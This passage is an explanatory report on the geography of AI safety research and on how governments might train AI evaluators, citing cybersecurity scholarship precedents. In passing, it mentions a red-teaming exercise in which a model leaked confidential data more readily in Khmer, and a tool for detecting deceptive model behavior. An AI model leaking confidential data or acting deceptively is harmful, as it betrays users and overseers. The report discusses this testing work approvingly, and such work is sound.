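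Montreal is home to Mila, which came second among organizations leading conference papers, and to the safety research group LawZero. Yet it appears in a recent argument for opening more safety centers as a city with many technology workers and no center. "Center" there meant a shared office for people in the safety community, so Montreal can lack one and still produce many safety papers.

### China

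Most of these counts omit China or cover it incompletely. The Almanac includes only publications with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made it hard for foreign researchers to get data on Chinese-language publications. Interface left out China's domestic workforce for lack of data. The September 2025 headcount omitted many Chinese groups. In the effective altruism survey, about 7% of respondents were from low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those were from Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

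Even so, China is a major producer of safety research by the Almanac's broad definition. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in the world by number of articles, and Tsinghua has more articles among the most-cited 10% than any other organization. Chinese output rose 365% between 2019 and 2024. If both countries' output grew at a steady rate, China published about 2,100 articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500, and China would have overtaken the United States in 2025.

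It is harder to tell whether Chinese researchers are less interested in safety. Chinese authors appear on 33% of all top-cited AI articles but only 16% of top-cited safety articles. Both figures cover only English-language articles, so language could explain the gap only if Chinese researchers were more likely to publish safety work in Chinese than other AI work. They may be, since work on domestic rules and products has a mostly domestic audience, but there is no good evidence either way. Chinese institutions seem to give safety a smaller share of their English-language research than American ones do, but it remains unclear how many safety researchers China has.

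### What concentration costs and gains

The clearest drawback of this concentration is weak testing in languages and places that few researchers know. In Singapore's 2026 red-teaming exercise, one application leaked confidential data far more easily in Khmer than in English. That weakness may come from a shortage of Khmer training data. Concentration didn't cause it, but a field with hardly anyone in Cambodia is less likely to find it. Companies can hire translators and overseas contractors to help word the tests, but someone still has to know which stereotypes or scams to look for.

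People who live and work close together may also come to worry about the same things, a concern Kalkar and colleagues have about evaluators. Having two main centers, London and the Bay Area, helps a little. Some people in the field think the two have different priorities and that the disagreement improves the work of both.

The benefits are harder to measure. Beginners can find mentors, who in turn gain colleagues, and someone might drop a bad idea after a conversation over lunch instead of working on it for a month. MATS ranks first among organizations leading conference papers, which suggests that bringing fellows and mentors together works, though fellows selected so carefully might have published a lot anywhere.

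How much these benefits matter depends on the work. A researcher studying the inner workings of an unreleased model has good reason to be near the company that built it. Testing whether a bank's chatbot gives sound advice in Marathi takes an ordinary account, a sensible method and a good knowledge of Marathi and Indian banking, so someone doing that work would gain much less from moving to Berkeley.

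## Training safety researchers outside the main centers

Programs in Cape Town, Nairobi, Manila, Singapore and Buenos Aires have started to teach AI safety research to people who live far from London and the Bay Area. They are small, usually with 10 to 25 places a round. A few report what some participants did next, but none appears to have published how many found paid safety jobs or how many stayed in the region. In India, the same agency runs a mass AI course and a government safety institute, but it hasn't published a route from the course to the institute.

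### Africa

AI Safety South Africa, a group based in Cape Town, starts people off with 12-week courses on alignment and governance, which it offered online and in four cities in 2025. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on a website where donors fund small projects, two of the group's courses had more than 100 participants each, and its director, Leo Hyams, has supported at least ten people who changed careers to work on AI safety, including a MATS fellow and an engineer at BlueDot Impact. If all ten had taken one of those two courses, about 5% of the participants would have changed careers. But some may have met Hyams in other ways, and some might have changed careers without help.

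In early 2026, the group ran a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. It accepted ten fellows, or about 1 in 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. MATS accepted about 1 in 18. The fellows came from eight countries, and only two of those, South Africa and Sudan, are in Africa, so at most four of the ten fellows were from African countries. The fellowship probably did more to bring researchers to Cape Town than to train local ones.

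The organizers also budgeted only $20,500 per fellow, about half of Kidd's estimate for an additional MATS fellow. About $400 of that was for computing, while MATS offered $12,000 in summer 2026, so computing could account for more than half of the gap. Lambda, a cloud company, supplied the Cape Town fellows with extra computing power.

The most detailed results come from a camp for 24 people that the Brazilian-founded Condor Camp held in South Africa in November 2024. Its report on Manifund gives percentages, which work out to small numbers of people. Eight applied for entry-level positions such as fellowships, and all passed the first screening, but only two got further. Six helped to start AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. The number who saw funding as a barrier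 to entering the field rose from five to ten during the camp, perhaps because participants learned how few paid positions there were.

The ILINA Program in Nairobi gives recent African graduates a seminar followed by a mentored research project. Its 2024 call for applicants offered each fellow $3,500, and the program has since sought money to pay $12,000. Its funding request, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, claims a "creditable record" of getting people into leading fellowships and governance organizations but gives no numbers. The listing *Junior Research Fellowship* shows that the program was still recruiting for governance and technical research in February 2026.

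All of these programs depend on short-term grants. A university could provide something more permanent. The University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance launched a research hub in September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The university's *About the Hub* lists plans that include fourth-year courses in AI safety and workshops on red-teaming. Its *Impact & Outcomes* mentions training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, which reads more like a target than a result.

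Training in AI policy reaches more people. A pan-African governance fellowship had 55 graduates in its 2026 class, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. In Nairobi, a fellowship for regulators and other officials had finished two rounds by January 2026, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026). These officials may commission audits or act on the results, but other people will have to do the auditing.

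### Asia

WhiteBox Research, founded in Manila in August 2023, tried to train complete beginners. Its five-month, part-time fellowship taught interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The first round had 53 applicants and 13 participants, with an average age of 21. They met for eight hours every Saturday. After two months, ten of them moved on to research projects, most with an outside mentor. Five did well in hackathons run by Apart Research, which then invited them to its research program. On average, participants went from feeling neutral about a career in safety research to ranking it among their top three choices.

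These are encouraging results for a group this young, but it isn't clear whether WhiteBox is still running the fellowship. It won a $93,200 grant for a second round in September 2024 and planned to open a third, in mid-2025, to people from across Southeast Asia. The grant reports by its co-founder Brian Tan end with the second round.

Singapore is recruiting people with more experience. Its first AI safety fellowship ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026, so it is too early for results. According to the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, each fellow would receive housing and S$5,000 a month, and each project up to $30,000 for computing. The mentors included researchers from Oxford and from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, a combination that would be rare in Berkeley.

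Singapore also has employers for graduates, while Manila has few. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, has opened an office in Singapore and works with the National University of Singapore, FutureCIO (2026) reported. The government has an AI safety institute. The institute and its South Korean counterpart have tested whether AI agents leak data during routine work, according to a summary published with the institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

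AI Safety Asia (2026) mostly brings officials and experts together. At a summit in India in February, for instance, it held a session on how governments should respond to AI crises that cross borders. The organization, founded in 2024, describes itself as a growing "capacity-builder" but hasn't reported training any researchers.

### Latin America

Two of Latin America's best-known training programs, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at a university in Mexico City, have closed. The region's largest remaining group is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members. It runs courses with BlueDot Impact, weekly workshops in which members reproduce recent safety papers in code, and a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, mostly through hackathons and conference workshops.

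According to a 2026 map of safety work in the region, no Latin American university has a laboratory for technical alignment research. People who want to continue after a hackathon mostly have to join an organization abroad. Nearly all the funding also comes from abroad. Coefficient Giving has made several grants totaling roughly $800,000, enough for about 20 additional MATS fellows by Kidd's estimate. A field with one main funder is fragile, and organizers in the region have already had to cancel outreach because of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were large donors.

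| Program | Began | People trained | Known next steps | Active in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | By 2024 | More than 200 in two courses; 10 fellows | At least 10 career changes | Yes |
| Condor Camp, South Africa | 2024 | 24 | 2 worked on evaluations; 6 started groups | No |
| ILINA, Nairobi | By 2024 | Not published | Claims placements, no numbers | Yes |
| WhiteBox Research, Manila | 2023 | 13 in the first round | 5 invited to Apart Research | Unclear |
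| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | 2026 | First round just ended | None yet | Yes |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | 2022 or later | A couple of hundred members | Papers | Yes |

### India's safety institute

The IndiaAI Safety Institute relies on existing universities and companies for its technical work, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own testers. Each Indian partner, or "spoke", sets up a "cell", and a small hub inside the IndiaAI Mission assigns it tasks according to its expertise. In May 2025, IndiaAI invited universities, research bodies, companies, startups and trusts to apply to become partners. The institute's job is to develop Indian tools, benchmarks and guidelines for AI safety, and to run training and awareness programs.

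This design should suit a large country with many languages. A cell in Chennai could test chatbots in Tamil while one in Guwahati tested them in Assamese, and neither group would have to move to Delhi. But a professor with a full teaching load may treat the cell as one more small grant, and there may be nobody responsible for testing a new model quickly.

The wider mission has also funded safety projects directly. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser reported eight in the first round. According to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house (2024), their subjects include tools for auditing algorithms, ways to reduce bias, and machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The second round drew more than 400 proposals and funded five, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, auditing for bias and testing the security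 of generative AI, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*.

Many of the rejected proposals were probably weak or had little to do with safety. Still, if only one in ten was worth funding, about 40 more teams in India could have done useful work. Funding such teams would add testers faster than waiting for students to finish a literacy course.

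It is hard to tell how much the institute has done. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as working to build trust in AI and connect its stakeholders. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that India still needed one. Both can be right if a body must test models itself to count as a safety institute, since India's is mainly a network. The same month, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Developing benchmarks had been among the first tasks on the institute's list 17 months earlier.

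The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras is one of the better places in India to learn this work. It has its own researchers and students, and IIT Madras has taken part in both of Singapore's red-teaming exercises. In December 2025, the center held a conference to plan an "AI safety commons", a shared collection of datasets, benchmarks, tools and advice for developing countries. The center's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* lists speakers from Infosys, Microsoft and Britain's AI Security Institute. A commons could help testers who have no mentor nearby. A student in Nagpur, for example, could learn a good deal by rerunning a published test on a new model.

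### From the national course to the institute

IndiaAI runs both the YUVA course and the safety institute, so it could easily link them, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Only organizations can apply to become partners, so someone who finishes the course and wants to test AI must first get a job or a university place at one.

An engineering student could take the course, become interested in bias, do a master's degree at IIT Madras and go on to work in a cell. But people could follow that path before the course existed, and admission to an IIT depends on years of technical study rather than a 4.5-hour certificate. The certified data quality analysts from India's job-training scheme might be more useful recruits, but the institute hasn't announced a route for them either.

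The institute's training mandate could eventually cover both groups. For now, the IT ministry is focused on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), though officials also said they were concerned about safety. A country that mostly builds applications on other people's models needs many testers to check those applications and fewer researchers to study the models' inner workings. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that national testing capacity could help India avoid burdensome regulation and sell to foreign markets.

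### Should people train where they live?

Supporters of clustering can point out that the new programs borrow most of their expertise from the old centers. The Cape Town fellows' mentors worked at places like MIT, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. WhiteBox's staff were still learning interpretability while they taught it. When they first sought funding, a commenter suggested they visit Berkeley.

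New centers also take up the time of capable organizers, who might achieve more elsewhere. They are hard to start because nobody wants to pay for a shared office in a city without safety researchers, and few researchers will settle where they have no colleagues. A successful center may attract people who would have been more productive in London or the Bay Area.

How much this last objection matters depends on whom a program recruits. Most of WhiteBox's 21-year-olds in Manila were not going to move to California, so the fellowship can't have drawn many researchers away from Berkeley. Cape Town's fellowship had participants from the United States and Switzerland, and Singapore's was for people with a record of strong technical work. Some of these fellows could probably have joined a program in one of the main centers, but the loss is small if they spend three months away and keep in touch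 with their mentors.

The strongest argument for training people locally is that many of them can't leave. WhiteBox's founders agreed that visiting Berkeley would be valuable but said many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find it expensive or difficult. Organizers in Cape Town present their city as an option for researchers who face visa restrictions elsewhere. PIBBSS, an organization that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety, chose Cape Town for a fellowship that began in November 2026. Moving is hardest for people with children, a mortgage or a partner's career to consider, and these are often the experienced managers and engineers safety organizations have the most trouble finding.

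People who stay also need paid work, some of which can be funded from abroad. The UK's AI Security Institute gave AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, $134,000 for research on how to evaluate AI, more than the group's $117,000 general grant from Coefficient Giving. But this is only one grant, and the work will need other funding to continue after it ends.

### Do the trained researchers leave?

Nobody seems to have counted how many graduates of these programs emigrate, but the programs' definitions of success suggest that quite a few might. Although WhiteBox wanted to build a safety community in Southeast Asia, one of its main goals was to get a fellow into a program such as MATS, which would probably have meant a move to Berkeley or London. AI Safety South Africa lists a MATS fellow among its successes. According to the Latin American map, training in the region mostly sends people elsewhere.

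The safety field may not suffer when trained researchers move abroad. A Filipino researcher who joins a London evaluator adds as much to the field as a British one, and could later mentor people in Manila by video call. A government would see it differently. If India paid to train 100 evaluators and 80 moved to San Francisco, 20 would be left to check the systems used by Indian hospitals and banks, and they might be the ones who had the least success applying abroad.

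Training for local work, such as testing chatbots in regional languages, might keep more graduates in their home countries, since most interpretability jobs are overseas. There is no evidence yet that this works, but programs could easily check by asking graduates a year later what job they have and which country they live in.

### Whose risks should they study?

Many people outside the main centers object more to what safety researchers work on than to where they work. Funders such as Coefficient Giving care a great deal about catastrophic risks, like AI escaping human control or helping terrorists make biological weapons. At a panel on trustworthy AI for Africa, summarized in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, an ambassador argued for starting with African concerns instead of speculative futures. In Latin America, the debate is mostly about bias, surveillance, jobs and dependence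 on foreign technology. Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI systems already harm.

Supporters of work on catastrophic risk reply that a disaster wouldn't stop at the borders of the countries that built the AI. Poorer countries could be hit harder, since they have fewer resources to respond and little say in how companies develop their models. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited research on getting governments in developing countries to worry more about existential risks, though a critic could fairly ask who decided that they should.

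Funding makes this argument harder to settle. When American donors pay for nearly every safety program in a region, local universities may see the programs as part of someone else's project, even if the staff chose their subjects freely. Donors can influence that choice without applying pressure, because applicants can guess which proposals will be funded.

Some programs have moved toward local concerns. The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, from a later round, lists African AI policymaking first, including how to turn evaluation results into advice for African governments. In the Philippines, AI Safety Diliman's projects include workshops with call-center employees about AI monitoring and productivity targets, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026). These workshops are worthwhile research on a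 large local industry, but they won't produce anyone who can test the monitoring software unless the group adds technical training.

The two sides have some common ground in *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could lose influence over the economy and the state as AI makes them less necessary. This idea resembles an old worry in Latin America about depending on technology and decisions from abroad. The two sides could still disagree about which project should get the next grant.

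The two sides are more likely to agree on testing in local languages, because it serves both. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African safety institute, public AI literacy campaigns, and an early warning system with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reported that technology executives in India want safety rules that suit the country's own languages. Researchers at Brazil's Federal University of Goiás have already built MiJaBench, a test in Portuguese and English, and found that how often a model refused harmful requests could change sharply depending on which minority group the requests targeted. People in Brazil need to know about such a weakness, and so does any company that relies on refusals to keep dangerous information from terrorists.

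A 2026 ILINA fellow is working on a similar problem. *Now* (ashioyajotham, 2026) describes building a tool that detects and corrects deceptive behavior inside a model while it runs, then testing whether it still works in Swahili. If the tool fails in Swahili, developers in California would have as much reason to worry as users in Mombasa.

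## How to design a national program that trains evaluators

An official who wants a mass AI course to produce evaluators should arrange the jobs before inviting anyone to train for them. Since 2001, for example, the United States has paid for cybersecurity specialists' degrees in return for government work. After agencies froze hiring in 2025, hundreds of graduates were still looking for the jobs they had agreed to take.

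### Two cybersecurity precedents

The American program, CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, covers up to three years of study. Scholars then work in government cybersecurity for at least as long as the scholarship lasted (US National Science Foundation, *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report*, 2026). Britain's CyberFirst gives undergraduates £4,000 a year and helps them find summer placements, according to the *CyberFirst Social Value Report 2025* (2025), written for the National Cyber Security Centre.

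| | CyberCorps | CyberFirst bursary |
|---|---|---|
| Students since it began | 6,146 | 1,399 |
| Graduates | 5,341 | 852 |
| Latest annual cost | $72 million | £3.8 million |
| Jobs | 4,724 graduates placed | 109 of the latest 116 entered employment |
| Main employers | Government and its research centers | Companies and government |

CyberCorps reports a placement rate of 95.3%, but this leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking for a job. Including them lowers the rate to 88%. The yearly rows in NSF's table don't add up to its totals, so they can't be used to measure how badly the hiring freeze hit the newest graduates. CyberFirst's placement figure may include jobs outside cybersecurity. Its bursary program costs about £33,000 for each student who graduates.

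From February 2025, agencies including NASA withdrew job offers to CyberCorps scholars, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Scholars who don't find an approved job within 18 months of graduating must repay their scholarships, and one student faced a $150,000 bill on top of more than $100,000 of earlier debt. The government then postponed the deadlines and hadn't yet made any of these scholars repay, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*.

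In 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, canceled its summer internships for scholars, some of whom had already lost a placement the year before (CyberScoop, *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) expected to place nearly everyone eligible within a couple of months. In June, its director still listed 1,829 technology candidates ready to hire, including CyberCorps scholars (Kupor (2026), *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*).

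Cybersecurity had plenty of vacancies and applicants, but too few government posts that new graduates could take. The country had an estimated 500,000 open cybersecurity jobs, and the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*).

AI evaluation would probably be harder to staff this way than cybersecurity. Any organization with a computer network has an obvious reason to defend it, but a company can deploy a chatbot without paying anyone to test it. Evaluators may also need access to a system that only its developer can provide, whereas cybersecurity students can build a practice network and attack it. Government security staff mostly protect their own employer, while a public evaluator often has to report problems with someone else's product.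 Britain has recognized professional standards for cybersecurity, but the equivalent skills framework for AI assurance is still in preparation.

### Estimate demand by role

A first estimate of how many evaluators to train can come from the amount of testing a country needs. If its hospitals, banks and public agencies run 2,000 AI systems that each need 30 days of testing a year, and each evaluator works 200 days a year, the country needs 300 evaluators. Auditors and red-teamers need separate estimates, because someone who can write a good test suite may be poor at questioning a bank's compliance staff.

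An official can get the number of systems from an employer survey or from laws that require testing. A survey is quick and covers every industry, but employers can say they want evaluators without promising to hire any. Laws create firmer demand, but for fewer people. The official could first train enough people to do the testing the law requires, then expand when employers start advertising jobs.

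Even a careful estimate doesn't help if nobody uses it. OPM launched a dashboard of the federal cyber workforce in 2023, but the Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that five of six selected agencies weren't using it. Estimates can also be too coarse to show which degrees or roles are needed. The research center CSET warned that if the government needed many people with doctorates, CyberCorps could be missing an opportunity to supply them. The sign of a bad estimate is that graduates trained for one role are unemployed while vacancies in another are advertised repeatedly.

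### Add a testing task to the basic course

The basic course could end with a 30-minute exercise in which learners test a fictional bank's chatbot. They would get a page of correct loan terms, ask the chatbot 20 questions, mark its answers, and report how often it was wrong and on which loans. The course team would plant the errors in advance, so software could check the reports cheaply.

Making the task compulsory would reach people who would never volunteer, but it would also lengthen the course for millions who only want to use AI, and some would quit. An optional task avoids this but loses people who underestimate themselves. Making it optional seems better, provided the invitation makes clear that the task requires no programming.

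Some learners will ask another chatbot to do the work. Signs of this would include a batch of nearly identical reports and poor performance in a later supervised task. A task can also teach skills without making learners more interested in a career. Cyber Discovery, a British program for talented young people, seems to have improved their skills, but the UK government's *Cyber Discovery Evaluation* found no evidence that it increased interest in a cybersecurity career. The report suggests that its methods might explain this, or that some participants had learned enough to know the work wasn't for them. If the second explanation is right, it is better for learners to find this out from a half-hour task than after a year of funded training.

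### Select from the results

Applicants who score well should go on to a second, harder task under supervision, since one short exercise can't predict who will become a good evaluator. Filling places after that by ranking applicants on their scores favors those who already program, and small differences between scores may mean nothing, although a ranking is easy to defend to rejected applicants.

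The alternative is to set a pass mark and draw lots among those who reach it. That would admit more varied people and create a fair comparison group for measuring the program's effect, but the best candidate might lose the draw. As a compromise, an official could sort applicants into accepted, maybe and declined, and draw lots only among the maybes. The UK government's *Upskill in Cyber pilot evaluation*, which covered a retraining program, recommended this three-way sort, within a fixed application period, to speed up selection.

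Some places should go to people who know the settings where the systems will be used, such as nurses and loan officers. If nearly everyone selected already works in technology, the mass course has added little to ordinary recruitment. If selection scores are unrelated to supervisors' later ratings, the program should replace the selection tasks.

Some evidence suggests that broad courses can lead students into specialist ones. The UK government's *CyberFirst Evaluation* (2021) found that about a third of CyberFirst's bursary students had earlier attended one of its summer courses, though many of them may have been interested in cybersecurity before taking the summer course.

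### Fund a longer supervised course

The main choice is between degrees, part-time courses and clinics. A degree gives students time to learn statistics and programming properly, but it takes years, and the field can change several times before they graduate. Part-time courses suit people who can't give up a salary, but they offer less practice.

The United States has chosen to train people through degrees. It has renamed CyberCorps and extended it to AI under NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, which offers universities up to $2.5 million each for scholarships. Students who specialize in AI must take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity, with summer internships and mentored research. The program is closer to evaluator training than any national literacy course, but it focuses on securing AI systems. A graduate might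 know how to stop someone tampering with a bank's chatbot without knowing how to test its advice on debt.

Oregon State University runs a cybersecurity clinic modeled on a teaching hospital. Students spend a year defending the networks of schools, local governments and nonprofits under the supervision of experienced professionals. An AI clinic could test chatbots for councils and charities that can't afford an audit. Trainees would practice on systems that real people use, and the clients would get a useful report. For career changers with some technical skill, this looks like the best of the three.

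Supervised training is expensive. MATS estimates that each additional research fellow costs $40,800, and the Office of Senator Gillibrand says the Pentagon's cyber scholarship program budgets more than $100,000 per scholarship per year. A national program is likely to run short of supervisors before it runs short of money, and the first sign would be trainees waiting weeks for comments on their work. Employers would notice the effects later. In a survey of CyberCorps graduates who had recently completed their required service, 14% said they had been told to take remedial training.

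### Secure access to systems

A government has the most leverage to get access for testing when it is buying the AI system. Its contract for a benefits chatbot, for example, can include a right to test the system, with access to logs and to the version that staff are about to release. Trainees could start by testing systems like this. For them to test a private bank's system, the government would need either voluntary agreements or a law.

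Voluntary agreements are quicker than laws, and companies may share more with people they trust, but companies can withdraw when a result embarrasses them. A law is harder to escape, but a badly drafted one may produce many documents and no working system to test. DSIT, the British technology department, notes that companies unsure what an assurance provider needs may also fear sharing too much and weakening their security. A secure room, a fixed list of records and a confidentiality agreement would partly address that fear.

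When nothing else is available, trainees can use models with downloadable weights, which they can run and alter themselves. Trainees can learn methods on these models but can't use them to find out how a particular bank has set up its product. An official should record how many days each trainee waits for access and how many planned tests they abandon. If every project ends up using an ordinary public account, this step has failed, even if the reports look good.

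### Arrange paid posts

In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, some CyberCorps scholars said no one should receive a scholarship unless a job exists for them. That would keep the program small, and an agency could still cancel the job during a long degree. Promising a job is more realistic if the course lasts six to 12 months, especially if the training budget includes the first year's salary.

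A program can also work with many employers, as CyberFirst does with more than 250 organizations, so that one department's hiring freeze would do less damage. CyberCorps doesn't count jobs with government contractors, though some of their staff may do similar work. An evaluation program could accept any employer that lets graduates test systems and report what they find. It would need stricter rules for graduates who test their own employer's products.

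A service requirement keeps publicly funded graduates in public work, at least for a while, but it is fair only if the government bears the cost when it can't hire them. A former White House official said in comments published by Route Fifty that leaving graduates in debt can hurt the program even after a hiring freeze ends, because professors may stop nominating their students.

Secondments, in which existing staff spend several months testing AI at another agency, seem cheaper than new posts, but they can fail to fill. In a US federal program for cybersecurity staff, agencies advertised at least 106 positions but only eight people completed a rotation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Cyber Workforce Program Saw Limited Adoption*. GAO cites a lack of eligible applicants and of support from managers in their home agencies. Managers might be more willing to release staff if the program paid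 for replacements.

The program should track how long graduates take to start a first job. More than 80% of the CyberCorps graduates who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025 did so within six months. If the program's own share starts to fall, it should admit fewer people until hiring recovers. CyberCorps paused new enrollment in fall 2025 and resumed it in January 2026, while many earlier scholars were still looking for work.

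### Track graduates

The program should ask graduates every year who employs them, how much of their time they spend testing AI, whether they have the access they need, and which country they live in. CyberCorps is a good model because it verifies jobs during the service period and surveys graduates for up to eight years afterward. In one survey of 440 graduates, nearly half had spent less than three years in their first position. Some had probably moved to another post with the same employer, so the program would need a follow-up question to distinguish promotions from departures.

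To measure the training's effect, the program also has to follow applicants it rejected. RSM's *Evaluation of DCMS Cyber Security Postgraduate Bursaries Scheme* surveyed both bursary holders and unsuccessful applicants. The two groups may have differed from the start. Choosing participants by lottery would largely remove this problem.

Officials can track graduates' jobs through surveys or through employment or tax records. Records miss fewer people but usually don't show whether an "analyst" tests AI. Officials can ask about this in a survey, but satisfied graduates may be more likely to reply. Every published job placement rate should therefore be a share of all graduates, including those who didn't answer and those still looking for work. The new CyberCorps rules require an evaluator who isn't one of the project's leaders, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

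### From 1 million learners to 48 evaluators

No country has published conversion rates for an AI program like this, so most of the rates below are assumptions. Two come from existing programs. In CyberFirst's advanced online course, 139 of 395 confirmed students used both training platforms to the end. At ARENA, the five-week technical course in London, 26 of 27 participants finished.

| Step | Rate or limit | Basis | People left |
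|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the basic course | | Starting point | 1,000,000 |
| Try the optional testing task | 5% | Assumption | 50,000 |
| Do well enough for an invitation | 10% | Assumption | 5,000 |
| Join a free online course | 20% | Assumption | 1,000 |
| Finish it | 35% | Sourced: NCSC | 350 |
| Get a place on the supervised course | 200 places | Assumption | 200 |
| Finish it | 96% | Sourced: ARENA | 193 |
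| Get a paid post | 60 posts | Assumption | 60 |
| Have the access they need | 80% | Assumption | 48 |

The program produces one evaluator for about every 21,000 learners. The largest losses come early, but the number of posts limits how many evaluators it produces. Doubling the posts would raise the number of evaluators from 48 to 96, while doubling the basic course to 2 million learners would add none. Even if only 1% of learners tried the task, 67 people would finish the supervised course, more than enough to fill 60 posts.

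The budget leads to the same conclusion. If each supervised place costs £30,000, slightly less than the cost of a CyberFirst graduate, and each post costs £70,000 a year, the 200 places and 60 posts would cost £10.2 million in the first year. For about the same money, the program could fund 104 places and 100 posts and end up with 80 working evaluators. However, the salaries would recur every year, so each new class would need either new posts or vacancies in existing ones.

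### What Britain spends on each aim

Britain has announced far more money for adopting AI than for checking it.

| Funding | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI skills and adoption package, June 2026 | More than £200 million | Includes £100 million for BridgeAI, which connects businesses with AI experts and training, and £53 million for new adoption and innovation schemes |
| TechLocal | £27 million | Connecting people with technology jobs in their area |
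| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | New ways to identify and address risks from highly capable AI |

If the package and TechLocal don't overlap, Britain has promised about £21 for skills and adoption for every £1 in the assurance fund. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* gives the package's total, and SME Web's *Government announces £200 million in funding to help businesses adopt AI* gives the breakdown. The OECD describes TechLocal.

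That ratio exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the AI Security Institute, which employs its own testers. The sums may also cover different numbers of years. But the £11 million is for developing tools and methods, not teaching people to use them, so spending on evaluator training is smaller than the comparison suggests. Some of the assurance money could still help trainees, since DSIT may use it to test new assurance methods alongside AI products in its adoption hubs.

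Other programs have money for training. According to NCSC's *CyberFirst overview*, CyberFirst's bursary is moving into TechFirst, a £187 million technology education program that includes £96.8 million for a strand called TechGrad. Five percent of TechGrad's budget would pay for nearly 150 graduates at CyberFirst's cost per graduate.

### The case for leaving the mass course alone

If the number of posts is the limit, an official may not need the mass course. A specialist program with 104 places could recruit from universities, hospitals, audit firms and security teams. The Pentagon's 15,000 applications suggest that paid technical training attracts plenty of people without a national course. In the United States, hundreds of the candidates on OPM's list might need only a few more months of training to test AI.

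Separate funding would also make each program accountable for its own goal. The literacy course could focus on teaching people to use AI and check its answers, and ministers couldn't present its millions of completions as progress on safety. Managers of the specialist program would have to justify its budget by the number of evaluators at work. If both programs shared one budget and one target, managers would be tempted to favor the short course, which can add 10,000 completions for the price of a few evaluators.

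The best argument for linking them is that ordinary recruitment reaches people who already know where to look. A loan officer in a small town may never see an advertisement for an evaluation course but might do very well on the chatbot task. Such people are also less likely to have ties to AI companies. Finding even a few dozen of them could justify the cost of the task.

An official should therefore fund the specialist course and its posts first, and test the task on a small scale. A pilot with 100,000 learners would yield about 35 qualified candidates at the rates assumed above. The program could ask them whether they had considered this work before, then compare their results with those of trainees recruited in the usual way. If most had already planned to apply, the program could drop the task and spend the money on another post.
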